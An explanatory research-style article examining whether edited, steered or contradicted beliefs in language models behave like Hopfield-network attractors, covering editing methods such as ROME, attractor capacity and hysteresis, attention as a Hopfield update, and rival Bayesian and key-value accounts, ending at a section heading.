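# Do language model beliefs behave like attractor states? Evidence from editing, steering and contradicting context

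## Beliefs, edits and attractors: the basic concepts

A large language model is a program that continues text, and its output contains many claims about the world. Some of those claims are wrong, out of date or unsafe, so researchers have built ways to change them after training, but the changes don't always last. One proposed explanation draws on attractor networks, an older theory of memory whose classic example is the Hopfield network of 1982. Each memory stored in such a network is a stable state. The network returns to that state after a small disturbance but moves to a different one after a large disturbance. Whether language model beliefs behave this way is an open question, and the answer matters for making corrections last.

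Suppose someone edits a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When a user asks where the tower is, the model answers "Rome". The user replies that this sounds wrong, and the model then answers "Paris".

Ma, Ju and colleagues measured how often this happens in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024). They planted 50 false facts, one at a time, in Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model from Meta, and had GPT-4 chat with the edited model about related topics. In 38% of the conversations, the model gave the new answer, then denied it and went back to the old one. In another 22%, it dropped the new answer without settling on either. A larger test used ROME, an editing method that rewrites a single weight matrix (Meng, Bau and colleagues, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). When asked directly, the edited models gave the new answer 99.9% of the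 time. When the user raised doubts, this fell to 16.9%, and the old answer appeared in 40.7% of replies. One of the two prompts used to raise doubts suggests the old answer, so part of that 40.7% may be agreement with the user.

On the attractor reading, "Paris" is a stable state and the edit did not push the model far enough out of it. *A Philosophy of Model Editing*, a 2026 ICLR Blogposts essay that reports no experiment, makes roughly this argument. It says that many "attractor pathways" lead to a fact and one update rarely removes them all, so edited facts often come back. A simpler explanation is that the edit missed some copies of the fact. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) found particular components late in the network that still carried the old answer after an edit and fed it back into the computation when the prompt mentioned that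 answer. This can happen without anything pulling the model back toward a stable state. A chat model may also defer to an objection whether or not it has been edited. Telling these accounts apart requires some idea of what happens inside the model.

### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each token position keeps a running vector that the layers read from and add to, and this running vector is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how these models work internally, describes it as the shared channel through which the parts of the network exchange information. Meng and colleagues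 write the update at each layer as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where hₗ is the residual stream after layer l. The attention term aₗ brings in information from earlier tokens. It is how the vector at the last word of "The Eiffel Tower is in" picks up anything about the tower. The term mₗ comes from a feed-forward network, usually called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position by itself. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones.

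After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The program picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again to get the next token.

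Facts about a subject seem to enter this computation early. Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, then reran the noisy prompt while restoring one internal vector at a time to its value from the clean run. Copying a vector from one run into another is called activation patching. Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, on the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points, and the MLPs accounted for most of the effect at that position. So the MLPs appear to produce properties of the Space Needle as soon as the name is complete, and attention in later layers carries the relevant one to the end of the prompt.

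A ROME edit depends on the subject's name appearing in the prompt. *But is it really in Rome?*, a LessWrong post that tests ROME mostly on GPT-2, examines an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the Eiffel Tower, the edited model gave a route past the Colosseum. But it completed "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum", as if it had not been edited, and when prompted about Paris, it still placed the tower there.

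The edit changes more than one output word. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compares the internal features the model uses before and after the same change of city. After the edit, the model no longer used features that respond most strongly to phrases such as one placing the Louvre in Paris. Instead, it used features that respond to text about Rome, including a passage on its rival popes.

### What researchers measure when they speak of belief

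It would be odd to say that the edited GPT-2 believes the tower is in Rome. A suitable working definition of a belief for these experiments is a proposition that a model treats as true across questions, tasks and challenges. Using the word this way doesn't imply anything about whether the model has experiences.

Some researchers measure belief from behaviour alone. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) follows the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel in saying that a model believes a claim if it consistently outputs that claim, or text in keeping with it, when asked directly. Herrmann and Levinstein instead look for an internal representation of truth that is accurate, coherent across related claims, uniform across subject areas, and used when the model produces its output. Researchers often search for such a representation with a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts from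 the model's activations whether the model treats a sentence as true. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues use both behavioural and internal evidence to measure what they call belief depth, which is how far an implanted belief generalises, survives challenge and resembles genuine knowledge inside the model.

One correct answer is weak evidence by any of these standards. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-32B updates such as new heads of companies. After editing with ROME, and answering without written reasoning, the model restated the new fact 90% of the time in the original wording and 38% when the wording changed. It correctly answered 3% of questions that required using the fact to work out something else, as when a model that has learned of a new prime minister must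 name the prime minister's wife.

A common way of scoring edits can hide such failures. *CRANE* (2026), a study of editing in models that reason over text and images, points out that this method gives the model the desired answer as forced context. The score then looks nearly perfect even if the model would reject the edit when reasoning freely.

A model can also use a claim in its answers without treating it as true. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in Qwen3-8B's prompt. Answers that used one of these facts almost always named the prompt as its source, and Sutradhar and Roger don't count this as belief. They don't treat an answer that omits the source as conclusive evidence of belief either, because training can stop a model from mentioning the prompt while changing little else. They therefore also examine the model's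 activations.

Not everyone accepts that language models have beliefs to edit. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) asks whether a model holds one set of beliefs, expresses the beliefs of different characters depending on context, or is more like a database filled by human curators. The best evidence that "belief" is a useful word comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026). The study used 500 cases in each of three fields (screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments) and gave each model 16 differently framed requests about every case. Some asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder used part of the answers to infer a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used that number to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs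 of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. However, the cases were all uncertain, and a judgement about whether a stranger has kidney disease may not behave like a belief about a fact as entrenched as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

### Three ways to change a belief

A researcher can act on the weights, the activations or the text.

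Knowledge editing in the strict sense changes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to change a chosen fact while leaving the rest as it was. Locate-then-edit methods such as ROME and its successors MEMIT and AlphaEdit compute a small change to selected weight matrices and apply it directly. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) instead trains the model further on generated documents, such as news stories and textbook pages, written as if the new claim were true. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 such documents per fact. Both kinds of change affect every later conversation until someone alters the weights again.

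Steering doesn't change the model's weights. While the model runs, the researcher adds a fixed vector v to the residual stream at some layer, so the activation h becomes h + αv. The vector is a direction associated with a concept, such as Rome, and α sets the strength of the intervention. The intervention ends when the researcher stops adding the vector, but any text the model wrote while being steered remains in the conversation.

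Text in the prompt is the easiest tool to use. The user states the new claim, or evidence against the old one, and it can influence the model for as long as it stays in the context. A new conversation starts without that text, from the same state as the last one did. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) also count external memory as a kind of knowledge editing. An external memory system stores updates outside the model and looks up the relevant one when a question arrives. When that update is a passage of text, this is a form of prompting.

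### Attractors, basins and hysteresis

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system moves towards from nearby states. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that end up there, and the size of the basin determines how large a disturbance the system can undergo and still return to the attractor. Hysteresis is a form of path dependence in which a system pushed into a new state stays there after the push stops.

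Let x be the state of the system and F the rule that produces the next state, so that xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ). A state x* is fixed if F(x*) = x*. A fixed state x* is an attractor if every state close enough to it converges to it when F is applied repeatedly. Its basin is the set of all states that converge to x*, and one measure of the basin's size is the distance from x* to the nearest state outside it.

A toy system with a single number shows all of this at work. Take

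F(x) = x + 0.1(x − x³) + u

where u is an outside push, zero to begin with. This rule has two attractors, at 1 and −1, and the boundary between them lies at 0. Call 1 "Paris" and −1 "Rome". Knock the state from 1 down to 0.4 and it climbs back to 1. Knock it down to −0.1 and it ends at −1. Now try a steady push. With u = −0.02 the state sags to about 0.88, and it recovers when the push stops. With u = −0.06 the Paris attractor no longer exists, and the state slides all the way to about −1.22. Set u back to zero and it settles at −1. The push has gone and the system is still in Rome, which is hysteresis.

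A model can support two claims equally strongly even though one survives less disturbance than the other. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, imagine a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief that Oslo is in Norway is the more fragile of the two. To score a claim's stability, they take each other proposition that the model does not reject and check whether the claim's probability, given that proposition, stays above a threshold for belief. The score is the share of propositions for which it does. Across 12 models and three subject areas, the claim's own probability typically explained less than half of the variation in this score. When a user repeatedly challenged claims of matched probability, the less stable claims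 moved more, on average, in 83% of the combinations of model and subject. This result shows a difference in resistance rather than in basin size, because it does not show that the belief comes back once the challenge stops.

### Where such dynamics could exist

To apply the theory to a language model, one has to say what the state is and what F is.

The state could be the residual stream, with each layer as a step within one forward pass, the computation that yields a single next-token distribution. This fits the idea of an attractor only loosely, because every layer has its own weights, so F changes at each step, and there are only a few dozen steps. Researchers can still test the weaker claim that a disturbance at one layer shrinks by the last. In the update equation, layers add to the stream and never overwrite it, so a disturbance persists unless later attention and MLP blocks write something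 that cancels or outweighs it.

The state could instead be the text so far. F is then one run of the model plus the choice of the next token. This is much closer to the textbook case, since the model repeatedly processes its own output with the same weights. But the text only grows, and the choice of token is partly random, so no state strictly repeats. The content could still settle, for instance if the replies keep naming the same city. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's inferred beliefs changed meaningfully while it reasoned, and they conclude that a belief sometimes belongs to one running instance and not to the model as a whole.

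Or the state is the weights themselves, θ, and F is one step of training:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here L is the model's error on the current batch of text and η is the step size. An old belief would act as an attractor in this sense if further training on unrelated text gradually undid an edit and restored the old answer. F depends on the training data, so an attractor under one dataset may not be one under another.

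Hysteresis is possible in only some of these places. With the weights, context and steering fixed, a forward pass gives one output distribution. The computation has no loops, and nothing carries over from an earlier run. If a researcher steers a model towards Rome, stops, and enters the original prompt afresh, the original distribution returns, however long or strong the steering was. An effect can last only through something that persists, such as text the model generated under steering or weights that someone changed. In practice, chat systems also store intermediate results for earlier tokens to save time, and results stored under steering keep affecting the output until the system recomputes them from the text without steering.

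The same reasoning applies to the Eiffel Tower. When the edited model goes back to "Paris" after a challenge, its weights have not changed, so the edit is intact. The model answers "Rome" again when asked the original question in a new conversation. Only the text has changed, so if "Paris" is an attractor here, it is an attractor across generated tokens. The evidence for that would have to come from how the replies develop after the challenge ends, because a single reply of "Paris" is not enough.

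## What attractor-network theory predicts about stored beliefs

The theory's predictions come from a network simple enough to solve on paper. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a memory that returns a whole item when given part of it. For example, the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" from a reference to a physics article should retrieve both authors, the journal, the volume and the page, and so should a misspelled version of the fragment. The network does this with simple units that keep updating one another until none of them changes.

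### How a Hopfield network stores and recalls a pattern

The network has N units, each with a value of +1 or −1. A state of the network is a list s of these N values, and a memory is a state that the network should return to. *Learning About Learning* (Caprioti, Haas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 100 units laid out as a ten-by-ten picture. The network stores the letters H and X, and it restores a damaged version of either letter to the clean original.

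Each pair of units i and j has a connection of strength wᵢⱼ. To store the patterns a, b, c and so on, one sets

wᵢⱼ = (1/N)(aᵢaⱼ + bᵢbⱼ + cᵢcⱼ + …)

with wᵢᵢ = 0. This is the Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. If two units have the same value in a pattern, that pattern adds 1/N to their connection, and if they have opposite values, it subtracts 1/N. All the patterns share the same connections. As Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, points out, no single connection contains a readable copy of any memory.

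To recall a memory, one starts the network in some state and updates the units one at a time in random order. Unit i receives the input

fᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ

and takes the sign of that input as its new value. The process stops when every unit already agrees with its input.

Suppose a network of eight units stores two patterns, a = (+ + + + − − − −) and b = (+ + − − + + − −). If the network starts from a with the first unit flipped to −1, the input to that unit is +0.75, so it flips back to +1. The inputs to the other seven units agree in sign with their current values, so those units stay the same. The network thus recalls a without comparing the damaged state with a list of memories.

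Recall always ends because each flip lowers a quantity that physicists call the energy:

E = −½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

Suppose only unit i flips. Since wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ, the terms that contain sᵢ add up to −sᵢfᵢ, and flipping sᵢ changes the energy by

ΔE = 2sᵢfᵢ

where sᵢ is the old value. A unit flips only when its old value and its input have opposite signs, so ΔE is negative. In the eight-unit example, the energy falls from −1.5 to −3. The network has finitely many states and can't return to a higher energy, so it must stop. This stopping point is a state that no single flip can improve, which makes it an attractor in the sense defined earlier.

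The proof requires symmetric connections and units that update one at a time. If all units update together, the network can alternate between two states forever. The proof also doesn't show which low point the network will reach, and that point may not be the intended memory.

### Crosstalk and the capacity limit

How many memories fit depends on how much they disturb one another. Define the overlap of the current state with pattern a as

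m(a) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢsᵢ

It is 1 when the state equals a and close to 0 when the state has nothing to do with a. Putting the Hebbian weights into the formula for the input gives, apart from a small correction for wᵢᵢ = 0,

fᵢ = aᵢm(a) + bᵢm(b) + cᵢm(c) + …

If the network is recalling a, the first term is the signal, because it pushes unit i towards its value in a. The remaining terms are crosstalk. When the patterns are random and the state equals a, the signal has size 1. Each other overlap is an average of N random signs, so it has mean 0 and variance 1/N. With p patterns in total, the crosstalk has variance of about p/N. The crosstalk flips a unit when it opposes the signal and is larger than 1.

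For a network of 1,000 units with 50 patterns, this almost never happens. With 138 patterns, it happens to about 0.4% of the units, or roughly four in the whole network. That sounds harmless, but four wrong units change the overlaps with the other patterns, which increases the crosstalk and flips more units. The simple estimate leaves out this feedback. Combining the equations that Dehghani gives for a very large network without random noise leads to a condition that includes it:

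√(2p/N) = erf(y)/y − (2/√π)e^(−y²)

Here y measures the signal's strength relative to the full crosstalk, and erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as y grows. The overlap with the memory after recall is erf(y). The right-hand side peaks at 0.525, when y ≈ 1.51, so the equation has no solution once p/N is above about 0.138.

At that limit, the recalled state still has an overlap of 0.97 with the memory, so fewer than 2% of the units are wrong. Just beyond the limit, recall fails completely. Lepre (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Forgetting in a Bounded Hopfield Network*, emphasises that the network loses all its memories at once rather than the oldest first. This is a case of catastrophic interference, in which new learning destroys much of what came before.

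The transition is less sharp in small networks. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, five memories were almost always stable. With 15 memories, about half settled within five errors of the intended pattern and the rest ended up in quite different states. With 500 memories, no stored state was stable, but the network still retained some information about them. It usually began changing more slowly from a stored state than from a new one, so one could often tell the two apart.

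The limit of 0.138 patterns per unit applies to the Hebbian rule with random patterns. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) puts the theoretical upper bound over all learning rules at two patterns per unit. Changing the energy function can raise the limit much further. Apart from a constant, the energy above equals −(N/2)[m(a)² + m(b)² + …]. Replacing the squares with cubes makes capacity grow in proportion to N² rather than N. According to *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025), an exponential function makes capacity grow exponentially while each memory keeps a large basin. So multiplying a language model's number of units by 0.138 does not give the number of edits it will tolerate.

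### Basins shrink and false memories appear

Storing more patterns in a network shrinks the basins before it destroys the memories, so a network close to its limit can hold a memory and still be bad at returning to it. If the starting state has overlap m with the memory, the signal has size m instead of 1, while the crosstalk stays about as large as before. Dehghani stored 18 random patterns in 400 units and flipped 28% of the units of one pattern, which left an overlap of 0.44. The network recovered the pattern perfectly. By the estimate above, about 2% of the units would be wrong after one round of updates. With 52 patterns, about 11% would be wrong, and the network would be much less able to correct them.

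Hopfield measured a basin in a network of 30 units and five memories. When the network started five or fewer flipped units away from a memory, it reached the nearest memory more than 90% of the time. The rate then fell smoothly, to 20% at 12 flipped units. So even in the original model, the edge of a basin can look gradual when averaged over many memories.

Attractor networks can also merge memories that are too similar. Hopfield stored seven random patterns in a network of 100 units, plus an eighth that was a slightly altered copy of one of them. When the two similar patterns differed in 30 units, both were usually stable. At 20 units they were usually distinct but had shifted, and at 10 they often merged into one. An edited fact resembles the fact it replaces, since "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" share a subject and relation.

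The network also has stable states that nobody stored, called spurious attractors. One example combines three random patterns, a, b and c, by giving each unit the value that at least two of them share. This majority state disagrees with a only where b and c both oppose a, which happens at a quarter of the units. Its overlap with a is therefore 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, and the same goes for b and c. *Analysis of Hopfield Model as Associative Memory* (2024) calculates the signal at each unit as ½|aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ|. This is never less than one half, so the state is stable because weak crosstalk can't flip any unit.

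*‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories* (Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer, 1983) gives the example of a network that stores "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey", where grey resembles black and white equally. The network can settle on "Walter, grey", a combination that was never stored and does not follow from the three memories. If beliefs behave like this, a disturbed model should sometimes give an answer that is neither the old fact nor the new one, and keep giving it.

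### Storing two answers to the same question

A small calculation shows what the theory implies for an edited fact. Let half of the units represent the subject, the Eiffel Tower, and the other half represent a city. Pattern a combines the tower with Paris, and pattern b combines it with Rome. The codes for the two cities are unrelated, so they agree at half of the city units and differ at the other half. Store Paris with strength 1 and Rome with strength λ:

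wᵢⱼ = (1/N)(aᵢaⱼ + λbᵢbⱼ)

At a unit where the two cities differ, the input is aᵢ[m(a) − λm(b)]. In the Paris state, m(a) = 1 and m(b) = 1/2, because the two patterns share the subject. Paris is therefore stable when λ is less than 2. By the same reasoning, Rome is stable when λ is more than 1/2. The network has both attractors when λ is between 1/2 and 2.

To ask where the tower is, we set the subject units correctly and the city units at random. The network's state then has an overlap of 1/2 with each memory, and it settles into the stronger one. At λ = 0.8 it settles on Paris, although Rome is already a stable state. At λ = 1.2 it settles on Rome. If something then flips more than 64% of the units where the cities differ back towards Paris, the network moves the rest of the way to Paris and stays there. The connections haven't changed, so asking the question afresh still gives Rome.

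Two attractors could therefore produce the reversals that Ma and colleagues found, although simple deference to the user could produce them too.

The calculation also suggests why entrenched facts should be harder to edit. If Paris has strength 3 instead of 1, the new fact needs a strength of 1.5 to become stable, 3 to be recalled when the model is asked directly, and 6 to remove the old attractor. An edit that passes the direct test may therefore need to be twice as strong to make the old answer unstable. The factor of two depends on the assumption that the subject takes up half of the units, so only the order of the thresholds carries over to other cases.

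### Weakening old memories and overwriting them

Instead of making the new memory stronger, one can make the old one weaker. Hopfield and colleagues started a network in a random state, let it settle into some stable state s, and subtracted a small amount from the connections:

Δwᵢⱼ = −εsᵢsⱼ

They repeated this many times with ε = 0.01. Their connections were sums without the factor 1/N, so each step subtracted one hundredth of what storing a memory adds. Deep energy valleys tend to be broad, so random starts end in them most often and the procedure weakens them most, even though it doesn't single out a memory in advance.

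In a network of 32 units and five memories, the easiest memory to reach attracted about three times as many random starts as the hardest before unlearning. Unlearning reduced this ratio to 1.4 and made spurious states much less common, but too much of it destroyed the stored memories. In the Eiffel Tower calculation, the equivalent step would be to reduce the strength of Paris. Halving the strength of Paris also halves the strength at which Rome removes the old attractor, from 2 to 1. In theory, then, corrections should work better if they weaken the old belief as well as adding a new one.

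Gradual forgetting can also prevent the sudden collapse. In 1986 the physicist Giorgio Parisi proposed limiting the strength of every connection. As Lepre describes the rule, each new pattern a changes the connection between units i and j by aᵢaⱼ/√N, and any value above a bound A is reset to A, while any value below −A is reset to −A. New memories then gradually erase old ones, and the network never reaches the point where it loses everything. With a suitable bound, only the last 0.04N patterns remain retrievable, or about 40 in a network of 1,000 units, compared with 138 under the plain Hebbian rule.

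*Forgetting leads to chaos in attractor networks* (2021) notes that such networks are sometimes called palimpsests, after manuscripts that were scraped clean and written over. In Lepre's analysis, memories fade because their signal weakens with age while the crosstalk stays the same. *Forgetting Memories and Their Attractiveness* (2019), a numerical study of Parisi's rule, found that a memory's basin shrinks exponentially with its age. An old memory may therefore still be stable, but a tiny disturbance may push the network out of it.

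Attractor-network models differ in what the network does after it forgets a memory. *Paradoxical increase of capacity due to spurious overlaps in attractor networks* (2025) analyses a model in which a cue for a memory older than a certain age retrieves the most recently stored memory, whatever the starting state. If repeated edits to a language model worked this way, questions about an early edit would retrieve the content of the latest one.

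These results imply that one of the theory's best-known predictions, that many edits will cause a sudden, general collapse, holds only if each edit adds to the weights without limit. If something bounds the weights, the oldest edits should be lost first.

### From Hopfield networks to attention

The link to transformers comes from a newer version of the network. Its state x and its stored patterns are vectors of ordinary numbers instead of +1s and −1s. Put the patterns side by side as the columns of a matrix X. The update is then

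x ← X softmax(βXᵀx)

The product Xᵀx measures how similar the state is to each pattern. The softmax function turns these similarities into positive weights that add up to 1, and the new state is the weighted average of the patterns. A larger β gives more of the weight to the most similar pattern. The update never raises the energy

E(x) = ½‖x‖² − (1/β) log Σ exp(β ξ·x)

where the sum runs over the stored patterns ξ.

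Suppose the network stores two perpendicular patterns of length 1, and the state consists of 0.6 of the first and 0.4 of the second. With β = 1, one update gives weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and further updates lead to an even blend. With β = 20, one update gives 0.98 and 0.02, and the next leaves almost nothing of the second pattern. For these two patterns, the even blend is the only attractor when β is below 2, while above 2 each pattern has an attractor close to it.

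Ramsauer and colleagues showed in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) that this update is the same calculation as transformer attention. An attention layer compares a query vector q, computed at the current token, with key vectors computed at that token and the earlier ones. It then returns a weighted average of value vectors:

softmax(qᵀKᵀ/√d)V

where the keys and values are the rows of K and V, and d is the length of a key. If the keys and values are both the stored patterns and β = 1/√d, one attention step equals one update of the network.

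According to *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024), the match holds only for attention with a single head and projection matrices that leave their input unchanged. Real models run many heads in parallel in each layer and learn separate projections for queries, keys and values. When the values differ from the keys, attention still works as a lookup, but the result is no longer a step down the energy function.

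Kelly argues in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models* that attractor structure is native to the transformer because attention matches the attractor-network update, but concedes that the equivalence applies only within a single forward pass. That conclusion is too strong. Basins become visible when a system repeats its update, and an attention layer performs the update once, then passes the result to a layer with different weights. The "stored patterns" are also vectors computed from the prompt, so they change with every prompt, while a belief learned in training has to be in the weights. Even a perfect match would show at most that attention can settle on something in the context.

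### Facts as keys and values

A better candidate for stored facts is the MLP. Meng and colleagues treat the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a linear associative memory. When the model reads the last token of a subject's name, the first half of the MLP produces a vector k, the key. The matrix turns it into a value v, which the MLP adds to the residual stream:

Wk = v

In this picture, k identifies the Eiffel Tower and v carries properties such as being in Paris.

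Crosstalk arises here too. The simplest way to store several pairs is to add up the matrices v₁k₁ᵀ, v₂k₂ᵀ and so on. With keys of length 1, looking up the first one gives

Wk₁ = v₁ + (k₂·k₁)v₂ + (k₃·k₁)v₃ + …

Every other stored value also contributes to the output, weighted by how similar its key is to k₁. Meng and colleagues instead assume that W minimises the total squared error over all stored pairs, which removes much of this crosstalk, or all of it if no key is a linear combination of the others.

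To insert a new value vₑ for the key kₑ, ROME finds the matrix that gives exactly vₑ for this key while changing the stored pairs as little as possible in the squared-error sense. The solution is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ

Λ = (vₑ − Wkₑ) / ((C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkₑ)

The matrix C records how strongly keys in ordinary text point in each direction. Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia. The vector vₑ − Wkₑ is the difference between the new value and the current one. Multiplying W′ by kₑ gives vₑ, as intended. For any other key k, the output changes by

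W′k − Wk = (vₑ − Wkₑ) × (kₑᵀC⁻¹k)/(kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

The fraction on the right is the share of the edit that leaks to k. If the keys have length 1 and C is the identity matrix, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. For example, if the key for another landmark has a cosine of 0.2 with the key for the Eiffel Tower, a fifth of the change from Paris to Rome ends up in that landmark's output. This may not be enough to change the answer.

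The matrix C reduces leakage when two keys are similar only because of something common to many keys. For example, the keys kₑ = (√0.2, √0.8, 0) and k = (√0.2, 0, √0.8) again have a cosine of 0.2. If C is diagonal with entries 4, 1 and 1, the direction they share is four times as prominent in ordinary text as either of the others, and the leak falls from 20% to about 6%.

With many edits the leaks add up. Unrelated keys of dimension d have cosines of about 1/√d in size, some positive and some negative. If n edits are about equally large and C is the identity, their combined leak on another key is about √(n/d) times the size of one edit. The keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 dimensions, so the leak from 100 unrelated edits would be about an eighth the size of one edit, and the leak from 6,400 would be about as large as one edit. The ratio n/d plays the same role as p/N in the Hopfield network, but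 here the errors don't feed back into the lookup, so crosstalk grows steadily and there is no critical number of edits.

A linear memory also has no basins. In 1982, Hopfield compared a linear network with his own, using a cue made of 0.6 of one input and 0.4 of another. The linear network returns 0.6 of the first output and 0.4 of the second, while his would, with high probability, settle on the first output alone. In the MLP, changing the key by δ changes the value by Wδ, and doubling δ doubles the change, so the matrix neither returns the value to Paris nor switches it to Rome.

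### What carries over to a whole transformer

In a transformer, softmax, the choice of a token and the functions that produce the keys are all nonlinear. The complete model could therefore have basins even though the matrix that stores its facts has none, but the Hopfield proof can't establish that it does.

Because the layers differ, a state that one layer leaves unchanged may move in the next, and because there are few of them, a disturbance can reach the output before it dies out. The weights are also not symmetric, so the energy argument no longer guarantees stable memories, though they are still possible. When Hopfield kept only one direction of each connection, the network made more errors but still had stable states. With other asymmetric connections, he could make it stay near one memory for a while and then move to the next.

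The idea of an attractor fits a transformer best in the loop of generated text, but even there the Hebbian rule does not predict which attractors should exist or how large their basins are. The theory's predictions about transformers are therefore qualitative, and only experiments can show whether they hold.

### Two rival accounts

Several of the predictions are not unique to attractors. One rival is Bayesian updating, in which the model treats text in its context as evidence and revises its degree of belief according to probability theory. For two competing answers the rule is

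log-odds after = log-odds before + sum of the log likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio states how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one answer is true than if the other is.

This can look like a threshold. If the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of Paris, and each message adds independent evidence favouring Rome by 3 to 1, the probability of Paris is still 93% after four messages but 5% after nine. Most of the change happens within a few messages, although each one shifts the log-odds by the same amount. Someone who plots only the probability could easily mistake this for a jump between basins.

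The other rival is plain key-value lookup with crosstalk, as in the MLP calculation. The model retrieves whatever its current input resembles, with errors from similar entries. *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) reports roughly this behaviour in older models. GPT-2 completed "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but answered "Chicago" when the prompt began by saying that the tower is *not* in Chicago. The larger LLaMA-7B gave the same wrong answer after eight repetitions of that sentence. Bayesian updating on the sentence would make Chicago less likely, so the results count against such updating in these models. They don't distinguish lookup from attractors, because in both accounts a word can cue the wrong memory.

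Hysteresis should distinguish the accounts better. In the earlier one-number system, with attractors at 1 and −1, the state leaves Paris when the push falls below about −0.038 and leaves Rome only when it rises above +0.038. Bayesian updating gives the same switching point in both directions. Kelly proposes a related measure, the resistance to leaving a mode of behaviour divided by the resistance to entering it, but reports no measurements. A ratio other than 1 would not distinguish the accounts by itself, because a Bayesian model with a strong prior for Paris also needs more evidence to leave Paris than to return to it.

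Any such test has to control for the text the model has already written. If a model has written "Rome" three times under steering, it may treat those replies as evidence for Rome after the steering stops. A fair comparison puts the same replies into the context of an unsteered model. If both models continue in the same way, the replies explain the persistence, and evidence of hysteresis has to come from a difference in what it takes to switch the answer back.

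The table lists six predictions. Hysteresis and return after a small push are the most useful for telling the accounts apart, and the resistance of entrenched facts is the least useful.

| Attractor prediction | What would refute it | Bayesian updating | Key-value lookup with crosstalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold for change:** weak pushes barely move the belief, and a slightly stronger one switches it. | The log-odds change in proportion to the push over the whole range. | Equal, independent pieces of evidence shift the log-odds equally. The probability follows an S-shaped curve. | The retrieved value changes in proportion to the push. The chosen word can still switch abruptly. |
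| **Return after a small push:** the old belief recovers during later processing, without new evidence for it. | The disturbance keeps its full effect through later layers or replies. | The belief stays shifted while the evidence remains in the context and returns when someone removes it. | Nothing pulls the value back. A fresh, undisturbed prompt gives the original answer. |
| **Hysteresis:** the new belief outlasts the push, and reversing it takes a push in the opposite direction. | The answer switches at the same strength of push in both directions. | There is one switching point, and the order of the evidence doesn't matter. The model's own replies may count as evidence. | There is none, because the output depends only on the current weights and input. |
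| **Entrenched facts resist more:** strongly stored facts have deeper, broader basins. | Resistance is unrelated to how strongly training established the fact. | The same, because a strong prior takes more evidence to overcome. | An exact edit replaces strong and weak entries alike. Resistance comes from copies stored elsewhere. |
| **Blended or third answers:** some pushes lead to a stable answer that nobody stored. | Third answers never appear, or disappear after any small disturbance. | Probability is split between the answers. A third one wins only if the evidence or the prior favours it. | Values blend in proportion to the similarity of their keys, and the blend has no stability of its own. |
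| **Sudden collapse under many edits:** recall stays good up to a limit and then fails for all facts together. With bounded weights, the oldest edits fail first. | Errors inside the model grow smoothly with the number of edits, and old and new edits fail at the same gradual rate. | No prediction, because a direct change to the weights is not evidence. | Errors grow steadily, roughly with the square root of the number of unrelated edits. Accuracy can still drop steeply. |

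## Facts planted in a model with known ground truth

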